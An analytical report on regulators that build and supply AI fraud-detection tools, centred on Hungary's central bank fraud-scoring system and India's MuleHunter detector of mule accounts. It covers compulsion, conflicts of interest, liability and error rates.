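# When regulators build and distribute the AI tools their supervised firms must use

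## What it means for a supervisor to supply the tools

On 30 March 2026 Hungary's central bank, the Magyar Nemzeti Bank (MNB), ordered Merkantil Bank, a lender in Budapest, to send more data about its customers' instant transfers to an AI system that scores payments for fraud. An MNB subsidiary runs the system. The order, Magyar Nemzeti Bank's *intézkedések alkalmazása és jogsértések tényének megállapítása* (2026), gave Merkantil until 31 July to comply and listed the fines the MNB could impose if Merkantil didn't, from 100,000 forints to two billion or more.

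A supervisor is a public body with the power to inspect, order or penalise the firms in its field. Supervisors mostly deal with AI by writing rules for how a bank, an online platform or an AI developer may use it, and checking that firms follow them. Some also build or commission AI and get the firms they oversee to use it. India's central bank built a tool that detects accounts used to launder stolen money. In 2009 the Chinese government told computer makers to ship a web filter with every machine. American bank regulators use their own models to estimate banks' losses in a crisis, and several governments now run safety tests on the most capable AI models. Each of these is a shared tool, meaning a single AI system, statistical model or test suite (a set of tasks and scoring rules) that many supervised firms use, or that a public body applies to all of them.

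### Who does what

When firms must use a tool, somebody has to write the rule, build the tool, run it, check that it works, and punish the firms that don't use it. In many fields, separate bodies do these jobs. For example, a legislature requires smoke alarms in rented flats, a manufacturer makes them, a laboratory certifies them, and a building inspector, who has no stake in which alarm a landlord buys, fines landlords who don't have one.

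In Hungary, the central bank holds most of these roles. The payment services act obliges banks to hand over the data, and a minister designated GIRO, the company that clears payments between Hungarian banks, as the system's operator, according to GIRO Zrt.'s terms of business, *Központi Visszaélésszűrő Rendszer Üzletszabályzata* (2025). GIRO belongs to the central bank, Magyar Nemzeti Bank (MNB), and the two launched the system together on 1 July 2025 (Magyar Nemzeti Bank, 2025). Magyar Nemzeti Bank's *Payment Systems Report 2024* describes how the MNB oversees the country's financial infrastructures and verifies that they comply with the law, which is not quite the same as verifying that a fraud score works well. The March order shows that the MNB also imposes penalties. Only the rule itself comes from elsewhere, though in 2025 the MNB was proposing amendments to make banks carry more of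 the losses from fraud.

Promotion is arguably a sixth job. In January, Lajos Bartha, the managing director who later signed the March order, told a Budapest conference about the system's contribution to fighting financial fraud, according to D&T's *Damages from Financial Fraud in Hungary on the Decline* (2026). This was not improper. Officials often promote their projects, though their audience can usually decline to use them.

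Considering the roles separately is useful because an objection to one combination may not apply to another. A body that builds a tool and also checks it has a reason to find that it works. When the builder also punishes firms for not using the tool, a bank that notices a fault may keep quiet about it. Neither problem arises when a body only builds a tool and gives it away.

### Offered, urged, expected, required

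Supervised firms may face any of four degrees of compulsion to use a state-built tool. In the weakest case, a public body offers the tool, and a firm that ignores it loses only the use of the software. In the second, officials urge firms to adopt it. India's financial services secretary, M Nagaraju, did this in April 2026 for MuleHunter, the Reserve Bank of India's detector of "mule" accounts, which fraudsters use to move stolen money (Rediff, *Banks Advised To Use RBI's AI Tool To Combat Cyber Fraud*, 2026). In the third, a supervisor announces that it expects firms to use the tool, though no law obliges them to. In the strongest, a law or binding order requires firms to use it, and those that refuse are penalized.

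Using the same system can be partly a legal requirement and partly a supervisory expectation. When the Hungarian system started, the law required banks to submit data on instant transfers, while the Magyar Nemzeti Bank only expected them to build the resulting risk scores into their own fraud detection. On the face of it, then, a bank could ignore the scores without breaking the law. In practice the gap is narrower, because the terms of business that GIRO Zrt. attaches to every participating bank's contract include building the score into the bank's own fraud check as a step of the service. The bank then decides, on its own responsibility, whether to execute the payment.

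The wording of an official document is a poor guide to how strictly regulators enforce it. A recommendation on sanctions screening by the Magyar Nemzeti Bank (MNB, 2026) states that it is "not binding on supervised financial institutions", but also that the MNB monitors and assesses compliance with it during inspections. In the conference talk *MI-vel a pénzügyi csalók nyomában*, Luspay (2025), the MNB director responsible for payments, was more direct about an earlier recommendation on fraud prevention, saying that banks must meet its expectations, that the central bank checks strictly, and that inspections were under way at 22 institutions. Luspay also said that reviews of banks' internal capital assessments would take account of how well a bank had followed the recommendation.

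The best evidence on why firms obey texts that do not bind them comes from the United States. *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (Parrillo, 2019) draws on interviews with 135 officials, industry lawyers, executives and campaigners across eight fields of regulation. It examines guidance, the advisory documents that US agencies issue by the thousand and that firms may legally disregard. Banks were a prime example of firms that mostly follow it. Each agency that oversees a bank examines it every one to three years or so, often for weeks, and the largest banks have examiners on site all year. The rules are so complicated that no bank complies with all of them all the time, so an examiner will always find something, and the bank needs the examiner to treat it as an honest mistake. A poor confidential rating can hold up a new branch or a merger.

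Under those conditions, following guidance is an easy way to earn goodwill. A former senior Federal Reserve official told Parrillo that a bank should never tell an examiner that something was only guidance. Another interviewee estimated that a business line worth $10 million or $20 million would not justify antagonising the agency, but one worth $100 million might. In one case, an examiner faulted a bank by citing an article the examiner had written for the Federal Reserve's magazine. The bank's advisers thought this improper, but the bank did not challenge it.

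Parrillo found that the pressure to follow guidance comes mostly from the structure of the regulation and very rarely from officials trying to coerce firms indirectly. The pressure also varies between agencies. A lawyer who deals with the US workplace safety agency repeated the common estimate that its inspectors could reach each employer once in seventy years on average, and outside the large firms the incentive to follow that agency's guidance is weak. The study's evidence on banking is limited. At most 11% of the interviewees were experts on the banking agencies, some of them had left an agency to advise banks, and the former Federal Reserve official could not tell whether clients actually took the advice.

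The study is also about documents, not software. Software probably strengthens the effect, because the supervisor can see more easily who is using it. GIRO Zrt.'s terms require a bank that suspects fraud in a payment to tell the central system within 30 minutes, and to report the result of its investigation just as promptly. A bank that ignored the scores would therefore leave a trail in the records of GIRO, its supervisor's subsidiary, whereas it might get away with ignoring an advisory circular for years.

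The mechanism depends on the same body, or closely connected bodies, both urging banks to use a tool and inspecting them. In India, the bodies are closely connected. Nagaraju is a finance ministry official, while the Reserve Bank examines banks. Its governor, Sanjay Malhotra, urged bank heads to adopt AI in general at a meeting in July 2026 (Mirza, 2026, *RBI urges banks to use AI, strengthen cybersecurity*). A month later, in *Winning in the AI Era* (2026), Malhotra gave bankers five reasons to use AI and said the list was not a mandate, but then urged every bank present to ask itself how it could speed up. The Reserve Bank's rules already require banks to monitor transactions for possible mule accounts, and new directions on freezing suspect money take effect in July 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *RBI Sets July 1, 2027, Effective Date for Money-Mule Hold Directions*). Indian banks must therefore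 look for mule accounts, and a senior official has urged them to use a particular detector.

### Why supervisors build at all

The most persuasive reason is that a fraud crosses several banks and each bank sees only its own part. Suppose a caller tricks a customer of bank A into sending money to an account at bank B, and within minutes the money moves on in smaller sums to banks C and D. Bank A sees one unusual payment to a stranger, and bank B sees a deposit followed by some withdrawals. Neither is strong evidence of fraud on its own. Before the Hungarian system, each bank searched its own database for fraud, "apparently with limited success", according to Doing Business in Hungary's *Hungarian National Bank* (2025). A clearing company already handles the payments between banks, so it can follow the chain, and the Hungarian law adds data on instant transfers between two customers of the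 same bank, which would otherwise stay inside that bank. Luspay named network effects and system-wide patterns among the advantages. This is a strong argument for one central collector with legal power to demand data, but a weaker one for making the supervisor that collector, since a clearing house owned by the banks could do the same job under the same law.

Cost is another reason. A fraud model needs engineers, data and constant retraining, and most of that expense is the same whether the model serves one bank or a hundred. A large bank can afford it, but a rural cooperative cannot. Malhotra expects very few Indian banks, and even fewer small ones, to build the large general-purpose models that underlie much current AI, and most to buy from vendors instead. In the same speech, the governor promised to keep promoting "common utilities such as MuleHunter". Without a shared state tool, a small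 bank may realistically have to buy a vendor's product it cannot check or go without one.

If one AI developer reports that its model refused 95% of dangerous requests and another reports 90%, the figures are hard to compare unless both used the same requests and the same rule for what counts as a refusal. Each developer also has an incentive to choose requests that make its model look good. A common test suite makes the results comparable, and a public body with no model to sell is an obvious candidate to maintain it. The same reasoning applies to banks that estimate their own losses in a hypothetical recession.

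The market may also supply too little protection because those who pay for it do not get the benefit. When a bank shuts down a mule account, the customers it protects are mostly at other banks. It may not have much reason to spend on protecting its own customers either, since customers bore 98% of the losses from fraudulent transfers in Hungary in 2024, according to MNB figures that Luspay presented. Banks in that position will not pay for much protection, and vendors will build only what banks will pay for.

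But a supervisor can attack that problem without building anything, by making banks liable for the losses. The MNB also proposed this, for cases where fraudsters impersonate the bank or where the bank fails to authenticate the customer properly. In support, Luspay cited a 69% fall in one year in the losses borne by customers in the Netherlands. That figure is less impressive than it looks, because customers' losses fall when banks start paying, whether or not there is less fraud. Still, liability gives every bank a reason to find a good detector and lets it choose whose to use, although it doesn't solve the problem of the missing data.

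### Counting a tool's mistakes

Claims about detection tools, which flag suspicious payments, accounts or content, are easy to misread because a tool can be wrong in several ways. Suppose banks process 100,000 payments in a day, 100 of them fraudulent, and a tool flags 1,000 payments.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Legitimate | 920 | 98,980 | 99,900 |
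| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

A miss is a harmful case that the tool fails to flag. Here it misses 20 of 100 frauds, a miss rate of 20%. A false alarm is a legitimate case that the tool flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of legitimate cases flagged, here 920 out of 99,900, or about 0.9%. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, here 80 out of 1,000, or 8%. The tool wrongly flags fewer than one in a hundred legitimate payments, yet 92% of its alerts are wrong, because fraud is so rare that even a small share of legitimate payments outnumbers it.

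Precision does not measure how many frauds a tool misses. Suppose the operator makes the tool far more cautious, so that it flags only 25 payments, of which 20 are frauds. Precision rises to 80%, but so does the miss rate. Both numbers are needed, because missed frauds harm the victims and false alarms can stop legitimate payments such as rent.

The trade-off depends on where someone sets the threshold. The Hungarian system gives each payment a risk score from 1 to 100, and the bank must decide how to handle a payment that scores 70. Its reasons may have little to do with fraud. Luspay reported that when the MNB inspected banks' own filters, it found that the number of alerts tracked the number of staff available to handle them.

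### What follows from sharing

When firms share a tool, its misses and false alarms can reach all of them. In a monoculture, many firms depend on the same or very similar models, so they err together. Malhotra warned Indian bankers that if a few models or vendors underpin decisions across the banking system, an error in them "ceases to be one bank's problem". He was talking about private suppliers, and later in the same speech he promised more common utilities. Does a tool from the supervisor carry the same danger, and does pooling everyone's data make up for it?

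Combining the roles also creates a conflict of interest. Auditors call judging one's own work self-review, and they treat it as a threat to their independence. Validation means that people who did not build a model check that it works as claimed. It is unclear who can do this for a model the supervisor built, because the firms with the most experience of its faults are the ones the supervisor inspects.

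Someone also has to answer to the people a tool harms. Malhotra told banks that "the model decided" is never an acceptable answer to a customer, and the Hungarian terms leave the decision on each payment to the bank. Customers can complain to the bank if it blocks an honest payment, but it is less clear what they can do about the score or the public body behind it.

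## Hungary: the central bank's fraud-scoring system

Fraudsters stole 41.9 billion forints (a little over €100 million) in Hungary in 2024 through 226,217 card and transfer frauds, according to the MNB figures that Luspay presented. Card fraud accounted for nine in ten cases but only about a quarter of the money. The average fraudulent transfer cost 1.6 million forints, about thirty times as much as the average card fraud. Instant transfers reach the receiving account within seconds, so the fraudster has often moved the money on by the time the victim notices.

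The MNB had told banks in March 2020 to manage the fraud risks of instant payment. In June 2023 the Hungarian parliament went further and passed an act requiring banks to send payment data, from 1 July 2025, to a central fraud filter called the Central Fraud Detection System (KVR, from its Hungarian name). The government's explanatory memorandum, *Általános indokolás*, explains that banks should not rely only on their own information when they screen payments.

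### From payment order to risk score

Suppose a customer orders an instant transfer in a bank's app. Before the bank forwards the order for clearing, it must send a description of the payment to GIRO, the MNB's clearing company. Section 55/D of the payment services act lays down this sequence, and Annex 2 lists the 19 items the bank must send. Magyar Közlöny (2023), the official gazette, printed both. Grouped by what they describe, the items are:

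| Subject | What the bank must send |
|---|---|
| The payment | Type, amount, currency, message text, time of receipt with system timestamps, and an identifier |
| How it started | Whether it answers a request to pay, who sent that request and for how much, and whether the customer used the MNB's standard data-entry method |
| The parties | Names and account numbers of payer and payee, their banks, and the date the payer's account was opened |
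| The payer's balance | The payment as a share of the balance, in five bands: up to 40%, 41–60%, 61–80%, 81–100%, or more than 100% |
| The device | An identifier for the payment app or other instrument, the device's location and network identifier, and its language settings |
| Authentication | Whether the bank used strong customer authentication (at least two independent proofs of identity), which proofs, and, if it used none, which exemption applied |

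Most of these are clearly useful for detecting fraud. A payment that empties an account is more suspicious than one that takes a tenth of the balance, and an unfamiliar location or language setting may mean that someone else is operating the customer's account. Oddly, the bank must report when the payer opened their account but not when the payee did, although the mule account is the one receiving the money. GIRO can partly make up for this because it can see when an account first appears in the payment traffic.

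GIRO then scores the payment. According to GIRO Zrt.'s terms, the system uses fixed rules and self-learning models to look for payments that depart from the usual pattern (anomaly detection) and to trace links between accounts (network analysis). The score runs from 1 (lowest risk) to 100. GIRO commits to returning it within 500 milliseconds, provided no more than 400 messages arrive in the same second. Its availability target is 98% a month, which allows about 14 hours of outage.

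Under GIRO's terms, the bank decides whether to execute, refuse or hold a payment, though whether the score alone counts as an automated decision under EU data law is a separate question. Daily News Hungary's *Welcome to the 21st century* reported at the launch that "AI will decide about money transfers" and gave the scale as 1 to 10, both of which GIRO's terms contradict. The headline was partly right about the practice, however, because an instant transfer leaves no time for an employee to read the score. Unless the bank holds the payment, it decides by applying a threshold it set in advance.

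If the payment goes ahead, the payer's bank must include the score in the transfer message so that the payee's bank sees it too. This is sensible because the payee's bank is the one that can stop the money from moving on.

Banks also report suspected frauds and the results of their investigations to GIRO, which builds those results into the scoring. The model can therefore learn from a fraud at one bank and use it to improve scoring at all the others, but how well this works depends on the quality of the investigations. If a bank treats a high score as sufficient proof of fraud and reports the payment as fraudulent, the model learns from its own output. GIRO keeps data on ordinary payments for one year and on suspected frauds for three.

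The KVR started with instant transfers only. Under the timetable in the 2023 act, banks add other domestic forint payments in July 2026, after the first 365 days, and foreign-currency and cross-border transfers in mid-2027. For those payments GIRO has 30 minutes to return a score. The KVR does not cover card fraud.

### How far the score binds a bank

The Magyar Nemzeti Bank (MNB) presented use of the scores as an expectation, not a legal duty, and banks told their customers the same. ING (2025) used almost the same words as the MNB, and Cofidis Bank also called it an expectation.

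Section 55/D(2) of the act requires a bank to take into account the risk information that GIRO delivers on time in all its payment-related activities. A bank that discarded the scores would therefore be breaking the law, not just going against its supervisor's expectations.

The law lets the bank decide how much weight to give the score. GIRO's terms confirm this, describing the score as one element among the bank's checks. On paper, a bank could give it very little weight and still comply. The MNB's expectations matter most here, because an inspector can press a bank about a weighting that no court would find illegal.

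That pressure fairly clearly pushes banks towards stopping more payments. According to Luspay, inspectors found bank filters that didn't work in real time, didn't stop payments automatically or didn't use all the available data. The MNB told banks to stop more payments and hire more people to handle the alerts. Those demands were about the banks' own filters, but the scores feed into the same filters. A bank that is unsure what to do with a payment scoring 70 knows that the MNB is more likely to criticise it for letting a fraudulent payment through than for stopping a legitimate one.

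GIRO accepts responsibility for maintaining and updating the model, but not for scores that are wrong, late or missing, so a bank cannot recover the resulting losses from it. For other breaches, GIRO compensates direct losses only, up to 10% of the fees the bank paid in the previous year. Since January 2026, it has charged 2.5 forints to score an instant transfer above 2,000 forints and 0.25 forints for smaller ones. A bank that sends a million of the larger transfers a month would pay 30 million forints a year, which would cap its compensation at 3 million, less than the cost of two average transfer frauds. In 2026 the cap is close to zero because scoring was free in 2025.

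A bank can refuse to sign with a private software vendor that insists on similar terms, but Hungarian law obliges it to take part in the KVR.

### The order against Merkantil Bank

In his 2025 talk, Luspay announced that the MNB would fine banks that were not ready for the system. Merkantil was not ready, but the decision in its case was milder than a fine.

Magyar Nemzeti Bank (MNB) examined the data that Merkantil sent between 1 and 20 July 2025, the first 20 days of operation. During this period, Merkantil never sent the location of the customer's device or its network identifier. It also left out the language settings, except for one field that the finding excludes, and sent only some of the system timestamps. Most of the gaps were in the data about the device, which helps to show whether the real customer is holding it. The MNB found that Merkantil had broken section 55/D(1).

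The order covers less than the finding. It requires Merkantil to send complete location data for transfers between banks and between its own customers by 31 July 2026, and to prove by 14 August that it does so. The decision sets no deadline for the other missing fields, presumably because the bank had already filled those gaps. The MNB imposed no fine. If Merkantil missed the deadline or broke the rules again, the MNB could fine it up to two billion forints or 200% of its annual supervisory fee, whichever was higher. The bank had 30 days to challenge the decision in court, but a lawsuit would not automatically have suspended the order.

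The MNB does fine banks for breaking payment rules. Six weeks earlier, it had fined UniCredit Bank Hungary 55 million forints for a long list of breaches, mostly from June 2024 and unrelated to the KVR (Magyar Nemzeti Bank, *intézkedés alkalmazása és bírság kiszabása*, 2026). It is hard to say why Merkantil was treated more leniently, since the published decision leaves out the reasoning. It was most likely because the inspection covered the first weeks of a new system, when GIRO itself was still in what its terms call a six-month learning period.

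Merkantil appears to be the only bank against which the MNB has published a decision about the KVR. The other banks may have sent everything from the start, or the MNB may have dealt with their gaps informally.

Merkantil was given until 13 months after the launch to supply data that the law had required from the first day. This leniency meant that, until the data arrived, GIRO had to score payments by Merkantil's customers without knowing where their devices were. The gap also affects other banks, because a shared model learns less about suspicious locations when one bank sends none. Advocates of a central system tend to overlook this weakness of pooling data. The pool is only as complete as the banks' IT systems allow, even when the law requires the missing data.

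Lajos Bartha signed the decision in place of Luspay, whose name and post also appear above the signature. Both men had publicly promoted the KVR.

### Who pays for the fraud that gets through

Luspay reported that customers bore 92% of losses from payment fraud in Hungary in 2024. They bore 72% of losses from card fraud and almost all losses from transfer fraud. The difference is partly due to EU law, which generally requires a bank to refund a payment that the customer did not authorise, unless it can prove that the customer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. But when a caller posing as the bank's security department persuades a customer to send money, the customer has authorised the payment and usually bears the loss.

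The MNB's liability proposals of June 2025 would change this by making banks pay when a fraudster has impersonated them or when their authentication was poor. The impersonation rule would matter more because it covers payments that customers make themselves.

Some of the losses may also come from banks reading the existing rules in their own favour. In the UniCredit decision, the MNB ordered the bank to follow the rule that use of a customer's payment instrument does not in itself prove the customer approved the payment. A bank that ignores this rule can reject a refund claim by showing only that somebody used the right app and password.

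It is unclear whether the MNB's proposals have become law. The government drafted a bill on the financial sector in the same year, Magyarország Kormánya's *a pénzügyi közvetítőrendszert érintő törvények módosításáról* (2025). Its opening paragraphs stress consumer protection and the security of digital transactions, but those aims fall well short of making banks liable for fraud losses. The change may come through EU law instead. Luspay pointed out that the draft EU payment services regulation would also make banks liable when fraudsters impersonate them.

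Who bears the losses affects how banks use the KVR's scores. As long as customers bear them, a bank has a commercial reason to discount the scores, because blocking a rent payment angers the customer. Only the supervisor pushes the bank to act on them. If the bank had to refund impersonation victims, it would have its own reason to take a score of 90 seriously, but it would probably also block more honest payments.

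### Fraud fell in 2025, but why?

At the Financial Fraud Summit 2026 in Budapest, Bartha said that the value of card and transfer fraud had fallen significantly in the first nine months of 2025, though it still came to 5 billion forints a quarter, according to Trade Magazin's *MNB Director* (2026). The quarterly average in 2024 was about 10.5 billion, so losses had roughly halved. The new system may have contributed to the fall, but these totals alone are not enough to establish that.

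The KVR can explain at most part of the fall in the third quarter. It started on 1 July, when six of the nine months had already passed, and it was still in its learning period for the other three.

Other measures taken at the same time could have reduced fraud, and the total doesn't separate their effects. In 2024 most banks began to carry out the MNB's recommendation on fraud prevention, which includes transfer limits and real-time monitoring. The MNB was also inspecting banks' fraud controls and running an information campaign for customers. The total also includes card fraud, which the KVR does not screen.

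A small number of large cases can also move the figures. Companies suffered only 749 of the transfer frauds in 2024, or 0.3% of the cases, but these cost 9.8 billion forints, nearly a quarter of all the money lost and an average of 13 million each. If companies suffered a few hundred fewer frauds, the national figures would improve even if ordinary customers were no safer.

A fall in fraud also doesn't account for the honest payments that banks stopped. Judging the KVR requires its miss rate and false alarm rate at the thresholds banks actually use, preferably calculated by someone other than the MNB or GIRO. The MNB's launch statement, Luspay's slides and GIRO's terms give neither rate and mention no outside evaluation. GIRO also does not publish the detailed rulebook.

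The MNB can produce figures of this kind, because it has done so for the banks. According to Luspay, the banks' own real-time filters detected no more than about a third of fraud in 2024, whether by card or by transfer, but prevented more than 92% of the fraud they detected. He attributed the low detection rate to banks running only a small part of their transactions through such filters. This gap in coverage is probably the best argument for the KVR, which scores every instant transfer for which a bank sends the data, including those from banks whose own filters are poor or slow. But examining more payments doesn't show how well the system distinguishes fraudulent payments from legitimate ones.

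The phased introduction allows a rough test of whether the KVR's scores reduce fraud. From July 2025 to July 2026 the KVR scored instant transfers but not other domestic transfers. If fraud fell faster in instant transfers, that would be some evidence that the scores help, because the information campaign and the inspections should have affected both kinds. The comparison would be imperfect because fraudsters go where controls are weaker. When banks introduced transfer limits in 2024, frauds against households above one million forints fell from about 4,800 to 4,300, while those below that sum rose from 11,200 to 13,100. A similar shift out of instant transfers would make the KVR seem more effective than it is, so the MNB would need to publish fraud figures for both kinds of transfer, along with the number of honest payments that banks stopped.

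## India: the Reserve Bank's detector of mule accounts

Hungary's system scores payments, while the Reserve Bank of India began with the accounts that receive the stolen money. It offers banks a tool for finding these accounts, but no law requires banks to use it.

The proceeds of one scam usually pass through several mule accounts before anyone withdraws the cash, and each transfer makes the trail harder to follow. Some account holders knowingly take part for a commission. Just as often, according to *Mule Accounts and Cyber Fraud* (2026), a commentary by the law firm AMLEGALS, holders take part unknowingly after falling for a fake job offer or the promise of a loan.

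Bank staff sometimes help fraudsters find mule accounts. In July 2025 police in Surat arrested eight current and former employees of RBL, a private bank, for allegedly doing so in return for money. A finance minister told parliament about the case in March 2026, in an answer that appears in TaxGuru's *AI Tool Launched to Detect Mule Accounts Used in Cyber Fraud* (2026).

Indians lost about 225 billion rupees to cybercrime in 2025, more than three-quarters of it in investment scams, according to home ministry data cited in *The Power to Freeze Money, and the Governance to Wield It* (Gupta, 2026). By June 2026, the suspect registry of the ministry's Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre (I4C) listed 3.29 million mule accounts.

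### What MuleHunter looks for

The Reserve Bank Innovation Hub (RBIH), a wholly owned subsidiary of the Reserve Bank, built MuleHunter.AI. Inc42's *RBI Rolls Out AI To Detect Mule Accounts* reports that RBIH tried the model at two large public-sector banks and that the Reserve Bank called the results promising. Shaktikanta Das, then the bank's governor, announced MuleHunter.AI on 6 December 2024, according to RBIH's newsletter (2025).

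Until then banks had mostly looked for mule accounts with fixed rules. For example, a rule might flag every account that receives more than a set sum in a day, which catches many legitimate shopkeepers and misses any fraudster who stays just below the limit. On its *MuleHunter.ai* project page, RBIH attributes many false alarms and slow checks to such rules. It also claims that its machine-learning model, which uses transaction data and account details, is faster and more accurate. The page gives no error rates for the model or for the rules it replaces.

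RBIH developed the model by studying 19 behaviours associated with mule accounts, according to MediaNama (2025), an Indian technology policy publication. MediaNama doesn't list them, but a Malayalam newspaper article by ജോർജ് (2026) mentions rapid transfers, customers' devices and network addresses, and fake identity documents.

Suppose a student's account has held small sums for two years. One afternoon it receives payments from six people who have never paid into it before, and within an hour the money is gone. The account could be a mule, or the student could have collected money from classmates for a trip and paid the travel agent. A model that weighs many signals together will still get some of these cases wrong, but it should separate them better than a single rule can, because the student collecting for a trip will probably be using the same phone as always.

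It is unclear how much MuleHunter benefits from pooled data, which was the best argument for Hungary's central tool. MediaNama describes a model that analyses patterns across banks, but RBIH's page refers to finding more mule accounts "within a bank's system", which suggests that each bank runs the model on its own customers. If so, the banks share a model and whatever RBIH learns from improving it, but no bank can follow the money once it moves on to another bank. AMLEGALS reports that I4C and RBIH agreed in May 2026 to share information from I4C's suspect registry, which should give MuleHunter some pooled information from police and other banks.

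The case for MuleHunter therefore depends more on cost. Suvendu Pati, a chief general manager at the Reserve Bank, said in August 2025 that banks were getting it free "for now", according to Asia Insurance Post's *15 more banks to implement RBI’s MuleHunter in next 2 months* (2025). That is a real help to a small bank, but it may be charged later. Hungarian banks started paying for their scores after six months.

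### From an offer to something stronger

Banks adopted MuleHunter slowly at first, then quickly. On 1 August 2025, eight months after the launch, five banks were using it, four of them large public-sector banks, according to Moneycontrol's *RBI’s fraud detection tool MuleHunter AI expands reach*. (MediaNama gives 15 for the same month, probably because Pati said that about 15 more were preparing to join.) The Reserve Bank had made wider use of the tool a priority for the year in its annual report (Petkar, 2025, *RBI's MuleHunter to be expanded to 15-20 more banks*) and had set itself a milestone of 20 banks. By 10 December, 23 banks were using it.

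Adoption then slowed. In February 2026 the Supreme Court recorded that about 26 of 53 banks had adopted MuleHunter, according to AMLEGALS. The minister also gave parliament a figure of 26 in March. The 53 presumably leave out most of India's many small co-operative banks, so the share of all banks was well below half.

In April, Nagaraju, the financial services secretary, asked banks to adopt the tool "at the earliest". Rediff reports that officials from the Reserve Bank and the police attended the same meeting. The tool is the Reserve Bank's own product, so with its officials present, a bank executive would have had trouble treating the finance ministry's request as a casual suggestion.

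It is difficult to establish how strongly the Reserve Bank itself has pushed banks to use MuleHunter. The Reserve Bank told MediaNama that it held no details of any circulars, guidelines or advisories to banks about the tool. The March answer to parliament, however, refers to "various confidential advisories" from the Reserve Bank on the misuse of bank accounts. Both statements can be true if the advisories tell banks to look for mule accounts without naming a tool. Nobody outside the banks and the government can check, which is a drawback of supervising by confidential letter. On the public evidence, officials have urged banks to use MuleHunter but have not required it.

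### The directions of November 2026

The next push came from the Supreme Court, which had opened a case on its own initiative about "digital arrest", a scam in which callers pose as police officers and frighten victims into paying. On 2 January 2026 the Reserve Bank had issued a procedure that let banks place temporary holds on suspect money, and in February the court told the home ministry to adopt it nationwide, according to Lokmat Times' *Digital arrest cases* (2026). On 4 August the court gave the Reserve Bank four weeks to circulate a procedure for mule accounts, as The Pioneer's *SC issues nationwide directions to tackle digital fraud* (2026) reported, but the final version took 16 weeks.

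The Reserve Bank's directions are six amendments, dated 27 November 2026, to the rules on how banks identify and monitor their customers. They cover commercial banks, small finance banks, payments banks, local area banks, regional rural banks and urban co-operative banks, according to EconoTimes. By 1 July 2027, these banks must have "suitable technological and other solutions" for spotting highly suspicious transactions and accounts, according to webindia123's *RBI issues new norms for payment banks to tackle money mule accounts* (2026). The systems must use objective parameters and limit the risk of flagging genuine customers. Press accounts of the directions mention no particular tool, so a bank can apparently buy one from a vendor, build its own or use the Reserve Bank's free detector.

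The Reserve Bank's examiners will decide what counts as suitable, which limits the banks' choice. An examiner could hardly tell a bank that the Reserve Bank's own detector is unsuitable, but a bank that uses a vendor's product may have to justify it. Parrillo found that American banks follow optional guidance largely to stay on good terms with examiners, and the same motive would favour MuleHunter in India. This is a prediction, since banks have until July to comply and there is no public record of an examiner faulting a bank for using something else. It applies most strongly to small banks, which are least able to defend another choice.

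The directions also specify what a bank may do in response to an alert. A debit hold stops money from leaving an account while the bank investigates. The Reserve Bank changed its rules on holds considerably between the September draft and the final text. Business Standard's *RBI proposes temporary debit holds on suspected money mule accounts* (2026) describes the draft. For the final text, the table draws on webindia123, Gupta and Business Standard's *RBI allows banks to place debit holds on highly suspicious transactions* (2026).

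| | September draft | Final directions |
|---|---|---|
| What leads to a hold | A transaction of 1,000 rupees or more that the bank's monitoring systems, including AI tools, flag as suspect | A transaction or account that the bank itself assesses as highly suspicious |
| Bank's discretion | It must place the hold immediately | It may place a hold, with approval at a higher level |
| Customer's time to explain | 20 days | 7 days |
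| Bank's time to decide after an explanation | 10 days | 7 days |
| Release if no authority orders the hold to continue | On the 31st day after the report to the police, and within 60 days of the hold | On the 31st day after the report, if the bank is satisfied with its enhanced check of the account |
| Latest start | 1 April 2027 | 1 July 2027 |

The first two rows matter most for AI. Under the draft, a model's flag would have been enough to freeze 1,000 rupees without anyone at the bank agreeing. The final directions require a person to approve the hold, and the Reserve Bank added that banks should avoid "mechanical application" of holds to whole accounts. An employee can now catch a false alarm from MuleHunter, or any other detector, before it affects a customer. How well this protects customers depends on the workload, because an officer with fifty alerts to approve before the end of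 the day will probably approve nearly all of them.

The shorter deadlines help some customers and hurt others. A shopkeeper with invoices can have the money back within two weeks, instead of the month the draft allowed. But if a customer doesn't reply within seven days, the bank must report the case to the police. Someone who lent an account to a fake employer may have no documents to send and may not understand the message. The Reserve Bank of India's (2026) draft rules on fraud risk for payments banks would give anyone a bank proposes to declare a fraudster at least 21 days to respond. That declaration has heavier consequences, since a fraudster loses access to credit for years, but the person can usually still use their money while preparing a reply.

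The draft limited the hold to 60 days unless an authority intervened. In the final version, the bank releases the money on the 31st day only if it is satisfied with its own check, and it isn't clear what happens to a customer whose bank is never satisfied. That customer can complain to a designated officer, who has 30 days to resolve the matter, and can go to court.

Gupta, an economist who specialises in co-operatives, describes the directions as "a transfer of judgement" to banks and doubts that small urban co-operatives can exercise it well. Small banks, unlike large ones, cannot staff a fraud desk around the clock. Gupta points out that in Singapore the police issue the orders that restrict accounts. That law, however, aims to protect people whom a scammer is deceiving, while India's procedure targets the receiving account. MuleHunter can produce alerts for a small bank for free, but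 someone still has to read each customer's explanation and decide within a week, and a better detector means more explanations to read.

### How good are the alerts?

MuleHunter was detecting about 20,000 mule accounts a month in November 2025, according to Rediff Money's *RBI Governor* (2025). Nearly 20 banks were using it, so the average was about 1,000 accounts a month per bank. Malhotra, the current governor, told students at the time that it had "a good success rate" but gave no percentage.

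The number of customers wrongly flagged depends heavily on the missing percentage, the share of alerts that are correct. If 90% were correct, 2,000 of the 20,000 accounts each month would be false alarms, or 24,000 a year. At 70%, there would be 6,000 a month. These figures assume that "detecting" an account means flagging it. If the 20,000 are accounts that banks had already investigated and confirmed, the false alarms would be additional and their number unknown.

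A precision of 90% would be a demanding standard. If a bank had 10 million accounts, 10,000 of them mules, a tool that caught half of the mules at 90% precision could wrongly flag only about 560 of the 9.99 million honest accounts, or one in 18,000. A tool can reach that precision most easily by flagging only blatant cases, so even a well-documented precision of 90% would be weak evidence that it protects people from fraud.

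Another problem with precision is that the directions define a mule account as one that someone uses for another person's stolen money "knowingly or unknowingly", so an alert on a duped jobseeker's account counts as correct. If AMLEGALS is right that unwitting holders are as common as willing ones, even a detector that made no mistakes would lead banks to hold the money of many people who had done nothing dishonest. Stopping the stolen money in such an account may be right, but holding the jobseeker's savings along with it is much harder to justify. This is a good reason for the preference for holding amounts rather than whole accounts.

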